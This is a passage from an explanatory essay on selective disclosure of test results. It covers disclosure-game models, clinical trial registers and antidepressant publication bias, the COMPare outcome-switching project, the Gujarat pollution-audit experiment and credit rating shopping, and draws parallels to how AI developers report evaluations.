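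Disclosure must also be free. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, credits Robert Verrecchia with a 1983 model in which disclosure is costly, for example because a published figure helps competitors. Suppose publishing costs a company 0.1 on the same 0-to-1 scale. If companies with scores below *t* stay silent, buyers value them at their average score, *t*/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, and *t* is 0.2. The bottom fifth of companies stay silent, and buyers can still infer that their results are poor.

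For silence to count as bad news, buyers and sellers must agree on which results are good. They usually do with apples, but a high score on a test of hacking ability may attract some customers and alarm a regulator. If the developer cares about both, it isn't obvious which result it would want to hide.

Finally, the buyer has to follow the reasoning, and the seller has to expect the buyer to. If buyers assume an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples, a seller with 20 apples is better off saying nothing.

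### How bad results can hide among missing ones

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* applies the same idea to sellers, some of whom have no information and can't prove that they have none. Buyers therefore can't assume the worst about every silent seller, so sellers with bad news can pass for sellers with no news.

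Silence can be ambiguous even when the seller has run a test. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent after a bad or inconclusive one, so the buyer can't tell which of those two occurred.

A simple version of Dye's model shows how much companies can hide. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share *q* of companies have no result, for reasons unrelated to their quality, and the others know their quality exactly. Buyers value a silent company at the average quality of all silent companies, and companies with a result below a threshold *t* stay silent.

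The silent group consists of companies with no result, which make up a share *q* of all companies and have an average quality of 1/2, and companies hiding a result below *t*, which make up a share (1 − *q*)*t* and have an average quality of *t*/2. The average quality of the group is therefore

[*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*].

A company whose quality is exactly *t* is valued at *t* if it publishes and at this average if it doesn't. If the average were higher than *t*, companies slightly above the threshold would also stay silent, and the threshold would rise. If it were lower, companies slightly below the threshold would publish, and the threshold would fall. It settles where the average equals *t*. Setting the two equal and multiplying by the denominator gives

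*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2 = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*t*²,

which simplifies to

(1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0.

The positive solution is *t* = (√*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), or more simply

*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

If a quarter of companies have no result, √*q* is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. Out of 100 companies, 25 have no result, 25 hide a result below 1/3, and 50 publish. Buyers value every silent company at 1/3, which is correct on average. But that is twice the average quality of the companies that hide a result (1/6), and less than the average quality of those that have none (1/2).

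Unlike in the original argument, a third of the companies that have a result in Dye's model withhold it, even though every buyer is fully rational and suitably suspicious.

### Whether people are sceptical of silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or show nothing. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was higher.

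The receivers knew that the sender always had a number, so there was no innocent reason for silence. In theory, a receiver who saw nothing should have guessed 1, and senders should have revealed every number above 1. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when they saw nothing. If receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing, for example, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it.

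Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. The receivers' guesses reflected their stated beliefs, which suggests that they really overestimated the hidden numbers and weren't just guessing carelessly.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who learns the hidden number after every round can discover that a sender who stays silent usually has a low number. Readers of company test reports seldom get this feedback, because a withheld result is usually never published later.

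Laboratory games are simple and have small stakes, so evidence from real markets is a useful check. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examined salad dressings before and after the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. The study combined label information with supermarket scanner data on purchases. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not.

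This partly fits the unravelling argument, since the producers with the best results disclosed them voluntarily. But the process stopped early. Mathios found that fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings. Producers of moderately fatty dressings could have used cheap, credible labels to distinguish them from the fattiest ones, but many didn't.

When labels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the labels should not have reduced these sales. The drop therefore suggests that shoppers had been too trusting, although the new labels may also have made some of them think about fat for the first time. Either way, the drop counts against Grossman's conclusion that a ban on lying is enough.

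Film studios offer another test, because they usually show a film to critics before its release but sometimes don't. Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) puts the share withheld at about a tenth. The studio has seen its own film, so audiences have little reason to think it has no information to disclose.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, examined 1,303 widely released films. Withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% more box-office revenue in the United States, and with a pattern of disappointment among fans. Their companion paper notes that the withheld films tended to be below average in quality. These findings suggest that some people bought tickets because they did not realise that missing reviews were a bad sign.

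The comparison is observational, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that how studios choose which films to withhold may affect the result. A studio might withhold the films whose audiences pay least attention to critics, and these films might have done well anyway. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, based on 856 films, contains some evidence against this. Withholding was associated with a 15% increase in domestic revenue, but with no such increase abroad or in DVD sales. By the time a film reaches those markets, people have usually had a chance to hear how good it is. If withheld films had loyal audiences, one might expect them to do better there too.

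The draft also estimates that moviegoers follow the reasoning for one or two steps. In the example with scores between 0 and 1, a reader who takes no steps values a silent company at 0.5, a reader who takes one step values it at 0.25, and a reader who takes two values it at 0.125. Following the argument all the way leads to zero. Most people in such a population are suspicious of silence, but not enough to make hiding a bad result unprofitable.

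Studios withheld only 7% of the films in the draft's sample, which is puzzling if withholding raised revenue by 15%. The draft's explanation is that studios overestimate moviegoers' sophistication. Senders in the laboratory did not make this mistake, and a company that learns from experience might not make it for long.

### When nobody knows how many tests a company ran

In these models and studies, a company has a fixed set of information and chooses what to reveal. A company that runs its own tests can also create more information, for example by repeating a test until it gets a good result. In Emeric Henry's model of this problem, in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), a company pays for research and can publish any part of it, but readers can't observe how much research it did.

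Suppose readers believe a company ran ten tests. If it publishes eight, they assume the other two went badly, so it gains nothing by hiding them. But the company could secretly run an eleventh test and report it in place of a failure. Readers anticipate this and expect more tests, up to the point where another secret test would no longer be worth its cost. The company then has to run that many tests just to meet their expectations.

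In the outcome Henry derives, the company publishes everything but is still worse off than if readers could watch its research, because it has to do more research. Henry calls this "The Cost of Proving Your Honesty" in the paper's subtitle. A company that intends to report honestly therefore has a selfish reason to want its tests observable.

Henry also finds that a law requiring companies to publish all their results can be harmful, because companies that can't select from their results have less reason to do extra research that may be useful to society. The argument for such a law is stronger in other cases he identifies, where companies do withhold evidence. The favourable outcome also requires readers to work out how many tests the company would find worth running, which is harder than the reasoning that many players failed to follow in the laboratory.

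Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, consider a company that runs tests one after another in private and can hide the failures. They find that the company can still persuade a sceptical reader if the tests are accurate enough and it shows enough favourable results.

As a simplified example, suppose a good product passes a test 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, each test costs $10,000, and convincing the reader is worth $200,000 to the company. A company with a good product needs 6.25 tests on average to collect five passes, which costs $62,500. A company with a bad product needs 25, which would cost $250,000, more than convincing the reader is worth. Five passes are therefore good evidence that the product is good, even though the reader doesn't know how many failures the company discarded.

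With a less accurate test, which good products pass 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, five passes cost about $83,000 for a good product and $125,000 for a bad one. Both companies would find this worthwhile, so the reader learns nothing from five passes and has to ask for at least nine. Low costs weaken the evidence even more. If the accurate test cost $100 instead of $10,000, a bad product could collect a pass for every $500 spent, and a company would have to show more than 400 passes to be convincing. Many AI tests are cheap to repeat relative to the value of a good score, so a few published successes can't rule out many hidden failures.

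### What a reader can infer from a blank

How much silence reveals depends on how common innocent explanations are. In the simple version of Dye's model, the threshold formula implies that a share √*q* of all companies stay silent, and that a share 1 − √*q* of the silent companies are hiding a result.

| Companies with no result | Threshold for publishing | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
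|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A company that reports no result for a test is probably withholding a bad one if nearly all companies have run the test, but readers can infer little from a missing result if most companies never have. Missing results also become rarer as more companies run the test, because more of them find it better to publish.

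Proof that a company ran the test rules out the innocent explanation for its silence, and the original unravelling argument then applies to that company. A public register that lists tests before they begin can provide this proof.

Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the threshold for publishing falls steadily as investors become more likely to find out whether a company has information, so even partial knowledge leads companies to publish more of their results. In the example where 25% of companies have no result, the threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.26 if readers have a 50% chance of discovering that a silent company ran the test, and to about 0.09 if they have a 90% chance. Companies that have no result also benefit, because with a 50% chance of discovery, readers value the silent companies that they haven't caught at about 0.40, up from 0.33.

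These figures assume fully sceptical readers. If readers value every silent company at 0.5, companies will hide every result below 0.5, not just those below 0.33. More companies will then be silent, but the results they hide will be less bad on average, at 0.25 instead of 0.17. A sceptic among mostly trusting readers should therefore suspect more companies of hiding something, without assuming that each hidden result is terrible.

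A company known to have run a test may still have a reason for silence that is unrelated to the result, such as a confidentiality agreement or a broken scoring program. Such companies count the same in the calculation as companies with no result, and companies with bad results can hide among them in the same way. If 4% of the companies known to have run a test could not have published any result, about 80% of the blanks would still come from companies that were free to publish their results. A reader can't tell which kind a given blank is unless someone can check the company's reason.

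## Trial registers and regulators' files, 1986 to 2022

Statistical tests and a company's silence can only suggest that results are missing. With a list of the evaluations the company started, anyone can count the unpublished ones. Medicine has the longest experience with such lists.

In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes proposed an international register of clinical trials. To support his proposal, he compared published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with trials that researchers had entered in a cancer database before anyone knew the results. In the published trials, patients who received a combination of drugs lived significantly longer than those who received one drug, but the registered trials showed no significant difference in survival.

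Because researchers had made the entries before the results existed, the results could not influence which trials got onto the list.

Registration remained voluntary for years. Pressure to require it grew in 2004, when New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, for suppressing the results of trials in children. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that these results showed the drug increased suicidal thoughts. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online, so no court ruled on the accusation.

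In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets common rules for leading medical journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005. It gave companies a reason to register every trial, because they could publish a successful trial only if they had registered it before knowing the result. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. It also required the organisations responsible for them to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register.

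### How preregistration works

Preregistration means stating publicly, before testing, which tests researchers will run and how they will score them. For an antidepressant trial, "the drug reduces depression" is too vague, because researchers can measure depression with several questionnaires and after four, six or eight weeks. A usable entry specifies the questionnaire, the week and the comparison group, and ideally how the analysis will treat patients who drop out. It also identifies the primary outcome, which is used to judge whether the trial succeeded, and lists the others as secondary outcomes.

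A precise register entry lets an outsider look for results missing from a published trial, as well as for trials that were never published. If a trial of a useless drug measures 13 independent outcomes, one primary and 12 secondary, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is about 49%, by the same calculation as for the company with 20 tests. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the results could therefore claim success about half the time, compared with 5% if they have to keep the one they named in advance.

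Researchers who preregister a study can still change their plans or report something unexpected, as long as they say so. Readers can then treat the unplanned finding with more caution.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long kept a nearly complete record of drug trials, though not to detect selective reporting. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to market a drug, and must specify the methods in advance. It later submits the results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. A company therefore can't easily keep a failed trial out of the FDA's file, even if it never publishes the trial in a journal.

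Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the journals. Lead author Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. The team found 74 short-term placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients, in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Some reviews were on the FDA's website, and for the eight older drugs the team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

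The researchers then looked for an article on each trial. They searched databases and reference lists and asked the drug's maker, finally by certified letter with a reply deadline. They matched articles to trials by details such as drug, doses, number of patients and principal investigator. Few articles identified a primary outcome, so the researchers treated the first comparison with placebo reported in each article as primary, because a reader would probably take it for the main result.

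| FDA's judgement of the trial | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, FDA did not | No article found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| All trials | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

Most of the questionable trials had failed on the primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones. The articles presented 48 of 51 trials as positive (94%), while 38 of 74 were positive in the FDA's files (51%).

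Anyone who only counted missing articles would have overlooked the 11 trials in the third column. In each of them, the result for the planned primary outcome was not significant, and the article highlighted a different result that was. Nine of the articles omitted the primary outcome's result, and the other two reported it less prominently.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They expressed the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations so that they could combine trials that used different questionnaires. The average benefit was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

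In the same study, the FDA's data give an average benefit of 0.37 for the trials that were published in journals. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it further, to 0.41. On this rough split, about two fifths of the exaggeration came from the reporting, and a list showing only which trials were missing would not have removed it.

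Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials, but by less than the journal articles suggested. The study can't establish whether the companies didn't submit the failed trials or journals rejected them. The team also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles.

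Some of the articles that reported a failure accurately still played it down. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers a larger set of 105 trials, 52 of which the FDA judged negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these 52, presenting 10 as positive. The other 15 were reported as failures, but five of their abstracts still concluded that the treatment was effective.

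### Grading the statistical tests

The antidepressant trials are a rare case in which analysts can check the statistical tests for missing results against a known answer. They can apply the tests to the journal articles alone, then compare the results with the FDA's files.

Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, looked for selective publication using a funnel plot that marks where results become significant. The plot of published trials was severely lopsided, and the gap followed the line of significance, a sign of selective publication. They also used a regression to estimate the benefit that a trial of unlimited size would show, and this corrected estimate was close to the one in the FDA's files.

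The methods performed better than most simulations would suggest, but the conditions were favourable. There were about 50 published trials, all comparing similar drugs with placebo in similar patients, and the selection was strong. The researchers also chose a literature they already knew to be biased. The result shows that the methods can detect and correct strong selection, but a single literature isn't enough to show how often they would wrongly find selection in an unbiased one.

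The excess-significance test would also have pointed to selective reporting. Suppose that all 51 published trials had the median size of 153 patients, split evenly between drug and placebo. The standard error of the benefit is then about √(2/76.5), or 0.16. If the true benefit is 0.41, as estimated from the journal articles, each trial has about 72% power, and about 37 of the 51 should have been positive. The articles presented 48 as positive. The chance of at least that many is below 1 in 10,000, and even with 85% power it would be only about 4%. The calculation is approximate, because the real trials varied in size and many tested more than one dose, but a reader could have done it without the FDA's files.

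The same approach overestimates the number of missing trials. With the FDA's figure of 0.31 for the benefit, the power is about 48%, close to the 51% of trials that were positive. Dividing the 48 apparent successes by 0.48 gives an estimate of 100 trials, 49 of them missing. There were actually 74 trials, 23 of them missing. The estimate is too high because 11 of the 48 apparent successes had failed on their primary outcome. The FDA's files identify each of these trials.

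### The newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Half of the trials were positive, about the same share as in the earlier comparison, and journals published all 15 of these as positive.

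The failures fared better than they had in the older group. Of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, seven appeared in journals as failures, or 47%. The corresponding share for the older drugs was 11%. (The 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 older trials here, while the 2008 paper counted 3 of 36.)

Six of the other eight trials were never published. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published together in a single article. Neither trial was significant on its own. The article pooled them and handled patients who dropped out differently from the primary analysis, and the combined result was significant. With the planned method, the combined benefit would have been 0.10, with a p-value of 0.27. The article reported the separate results on the fifth page of the results section and not in the abstract. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *Hiding negative trials by pooling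 them*, investigated whether such pooling is a distinct form of reporting bias.

The exaggeration also shrank, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, whose average benefit was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. When the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, both figures were 0.33. But the FDA approves the doses that work, so excluding the other doses removes many of the failures that a company might want to hide.

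It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the registers. The 2022 paper reports that registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005, after the journal editors announced their rule, and describes the policy changes as a likely cause of the improvement. It also mentions lawsuits and publicity about antidepressant trials, which might have been enough to cause the improvement on their own. The newer trials were also about three times as large. Five of the eight trials without a transparent article were of one drug, vilazodone, so the comparison depends heavily on the publication decisions of a few companies.

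### Switched outcomes and the COMPare project

The FDA's files cover trials for drug approval. For most other trials, an outsider has only the public register and sometimes a protocol. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how much an outsider can find with these sources. It examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines that requires trial reports to include every planned outcome and declare any change.

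For each trial, a COMPare researcher looked for a protocol that predated the start. If there was none, the researcher used the last pre-trial version of the register entry, which the register's archive preserves. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome, noting whether it was there and whether it had moved between primary and secondary. The same outcome at four weeks and at eight weeks counted as two outcomes. The researcher also listed outcomes in the article that weren't in the plan. COMPare counted a change as correct reporting if the article declared it.

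A second researcher checked the work, and a senior member of the team then repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

The articles correctly reported 74 of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes, presented four as secondary and left out 19. They also left out 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes, and added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction under CONSORT.

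Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction of its outcomes.

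Editors at *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said that they lacked the space to print every outcome. COMPare replied that the articles had room for an average of more than five undeclared new outcomes each. Editors at *Annals* considered register entries often vague or out of date and preferred to rely on protocols. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so nobody outside the journal could check them that way. Editors at *The New England Journal of Medicine* also suggested that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, which had taken COMPare's researchers up to seven hours per trial.

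The *Annals* editors also argued that a plan can turn out to be flawed and that investigators sometimes have good reasons to change it. COMPare agreed, and objected only to changes that the article doesn't disclose. The editors wrongly claimed that COMPare looked for exact matches of wording, when its researchers had searched for each outcome by hand.

Other disputes concerned individual outcomes. *The New England Journal of Medicine* gave reporters a list of six alleged errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues say that all six criticisms were mistaken, and that in one the editors had confused the fourth week of a 12-week hepatitis C treatment with the fourth week after it ended. COMPare was defending its own work, but it had posted its coding sheets online, and investigators and editors had a strong motive to search them for mistakes. It knows of only two errors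 among 756 discrepancies.

An undeclared change is not always selective reporting, since investigators can forget an outcome or run out of time to analyse it. COMPare deliberately made no judgement about motives. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies also examined whether the switch favoured significant results, and it did in half of the trials. Determining whether a particular trial was selectively reported requires the results that the article left out. Turner's team had these for the antidepressant trials because the FDA held them, but a public register usually contains only the plan until somebody posts the results.

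### Compliance with the US reporting law

The US law of 2007 was meant to fill this gap. It requires the sponsor, the organisation in charge of the trial, to post the results within one year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome. For a decade it was unclear which trials the law covered. Regulations that took effect in 2017 settled this, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

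For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote software that downloaded the whole register and identified the trials whose results were due. On 16 September 2019 there were 4,209. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

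Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-industry sponsors had, after adjusting for other features of the trials. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better than those with few, perhaps because they have staff who handle the paperwork. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

These patterns suggest that much of the failure to report is due to neglect. But once a trial was overdue, a company's trial was more likely than others to remain unreported. That could mean some companies deliberately hold back certain results, though DeVito and colleagues could not tell whether the missing results were worse than the rest. And when more than a third of the trials due have no results, a company hiding a bad one doesn't stand out.

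The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019. They found no record of any fine or other enforcement action under the regulations. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance. The team responded with a public website, updated daily, that names each overdue trial and its sponsor.

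That website lets anyone detect a missing result the day after the deadline, far sooner than comparing regulatory files with journals would. Detection also takes very little work, because software does it from the register's own dates. A sponsor can't blame an outdated entry, since the law makes the sponsor responsible for keeping it accurate. But in 1,523 cases the result remained unreported after the omission was detected, and readers still had to guess what the trial had found.

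### Gaps in the registers

DeVito's team classified about 21,500, or 7%, of the 316,342 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in September 2019 as covered by the regulations. A court ruling in February 2020 extended the reporting duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. That study found 1,468 completed trials by British universities that had no results on the US register in October 2020. Under the earlier reading of the law, only four of the trials in the study were required to have results posted.

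Many trials also enter a register too late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 64% of 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017 had registered before they began. An investigator who registers after seeing some of the data can choose a primary outcome whose results already look good. The entry then looks like a plan, and comparing it with the article will reveal no discrepancy. Registers record the date of each entry, so a careful checker can detect late registration, but journals don't always check. According to the 2022 antidepressant paper, many journals that supposedly require preregistration still publish unregistered and late-registered trials.

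An entry can also be too vague to check, or it can conflict with other documents. Conflicting plans let an investigator follow whichever one fits the results. For one trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in registers and one in a protocol.

Some trials aren't in any register. In the 2022 study's list of antidepressant trials, none of the six that never appeared in a journal has a register number, while only two of the 24 others lack one. Someone who relied on the public registers would therefore have missed all six unpublished trials, which were in the FDA's files. Some of them may have taken place before registration was usual, which would partly explain the pattern.

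Even the FDA's files have limits as a record. Both antidepressant studies cover only approved drugs, and only trials from before approval. A company may run more trials once the drug is on sale, and neither study shows how often those go unpublished.

Registered Reports are one way to reduce the incentive to hide results. A journal reviews a study's question and methods and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the study takes place, so a disappointing result gives the journal no reason to reject the article. By November 2021 more than 300 journals offered or required this, but Turner and colleagues regret that few major medical journals had taken it up.

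All these methods depend on tests being hard to run in secret. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients, several hospitals and an ethics committee, so an unregistered one leaves traces elsewhere. But an AI developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon without telling anyone, see the score, and then preregister the benchmark as if it had not yet run it.

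## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited, 2009 to 2015

Having outsiders run the tests is one way to stop a company from testing in secret. But these testers are usually contractors, and a client can influence what they report without editing it. The client can choose a tester known for leniency, end the contract after a bad result, or, if the contract allows, keep the report private. Testers who want more work therefore have a reason to find what the client hopes for. AI companies create the same incentive when they choose their own outside evaluators.

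If auditors differ in strictness, a company that hires the most lenient one gets about the same report as if it had hired them all and published only the most favorable result. Because the company commissions one audit and publishes it, a register of audits would show no missing reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

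By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed in conversation that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for the reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the old rules.

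Under the reform, plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also introduced back-checks, in which a team from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which ones the researchers would select. If readings were selected independently, an auditor who falsified ten of them would have an 89% chance of at least one being back-checked.

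A single disagreement between an audit and its back-check proves little, because pollution varies from day to day and the median back-check took place ten days after the audit. Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise. If the two readings typically differ by one standard deviation at random, the average difference over 44 independent pairs has a standard error of 1/√44, or 0.15. If an auditor consistently understated pollution by 0.3 standard deviations, the average in the old system, the average difference would be two standard errors from zero. Readings from the same plant are related, so in practice detecting this takes more than 44 pairs.

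In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, measured as the average difference between each auditor's readings and the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-check teams to a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under both systems with independent measurements.

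The legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it. Most of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, so the plants passed without looking unusually clean.

| | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-check readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
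| Reform | 39% | 14% |

The caliper test looks for similar bunching beside a threshold. Bunching alone would not have proved the reports false. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, since going further costs money. Or industry might have persuaded the regulator to set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it. In either case, the back-checks should have bunched below the limit too. Instead they were widely spread, and 59% were above it.

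The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported, so some of the false reports made plants look dirtier than they were. This suggests that the auditors behind those reports hadn't taken the measurements. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to measure properly and document a very low reading.

Under the old rules, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, and the share of auditors' readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%, and removed nearly 70% of the average understatement of pollution.

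Advance notice of audits can't be the main explanation for the gap between the auditors' and back-checkers' readings. Auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers did not, so plants could have run their filters only on the day of the audit, which would produce a gap even if the auditor was honest. But plants under the reform also knew their audit dates, and most of the gap disappeared there.

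Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned and paid it than when the plant had chosen and paid it. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. Under the old rules, firms either lacked the incentive to measure properly or took measurements and reported different figures.

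The plants under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not significant.

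The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 points, which was not significant either. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in over 70% of cases when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore risked much more from an accurate report than a plant slightly over the limit did.

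### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the reform group got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a common pool, higher pay, back-checks and the accuracy bonus. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would achieve little alone. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even if there were back-checks.

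The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. The pollution levels that auditors reported for plants under the reform jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But anything else that changed for the reform group at that time could also have caused the jump. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they now expected more checks.

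The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

Back-checks also reveal only false reports, and about a third of the plants filed no report. In the second year, 70% of the plants under the reform and 64% of the others submitted an audit. Some of the rest had closed or changed products and no longer had to file. But the reduction in pollution was smaller and not significant among plants that submitted audits, which Duflo and colleagues take as a sign that especially dirty plants still under the old rules weren't filing. The law allowed the regulator to close a plant for not filing, but when the study began the regulator had no definitive list of the plants that had to file. To measure pollution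 at the plants that hadn't filed, the researchers had to visit them in their final survey.

### Shopping for a credit rating

A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely the bond is to default. The highest rating is AAA. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, an issuer could ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most favourable one. Economists call this rating shopping. An issuer that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating secret.

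Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of this practice in 2009. In their model, every rating agency is honest and its errors average zero, but the published ratings are still too high because issuers choose which ones to publish. The bias is larger for complex securities because agencies disagree more about them, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from.

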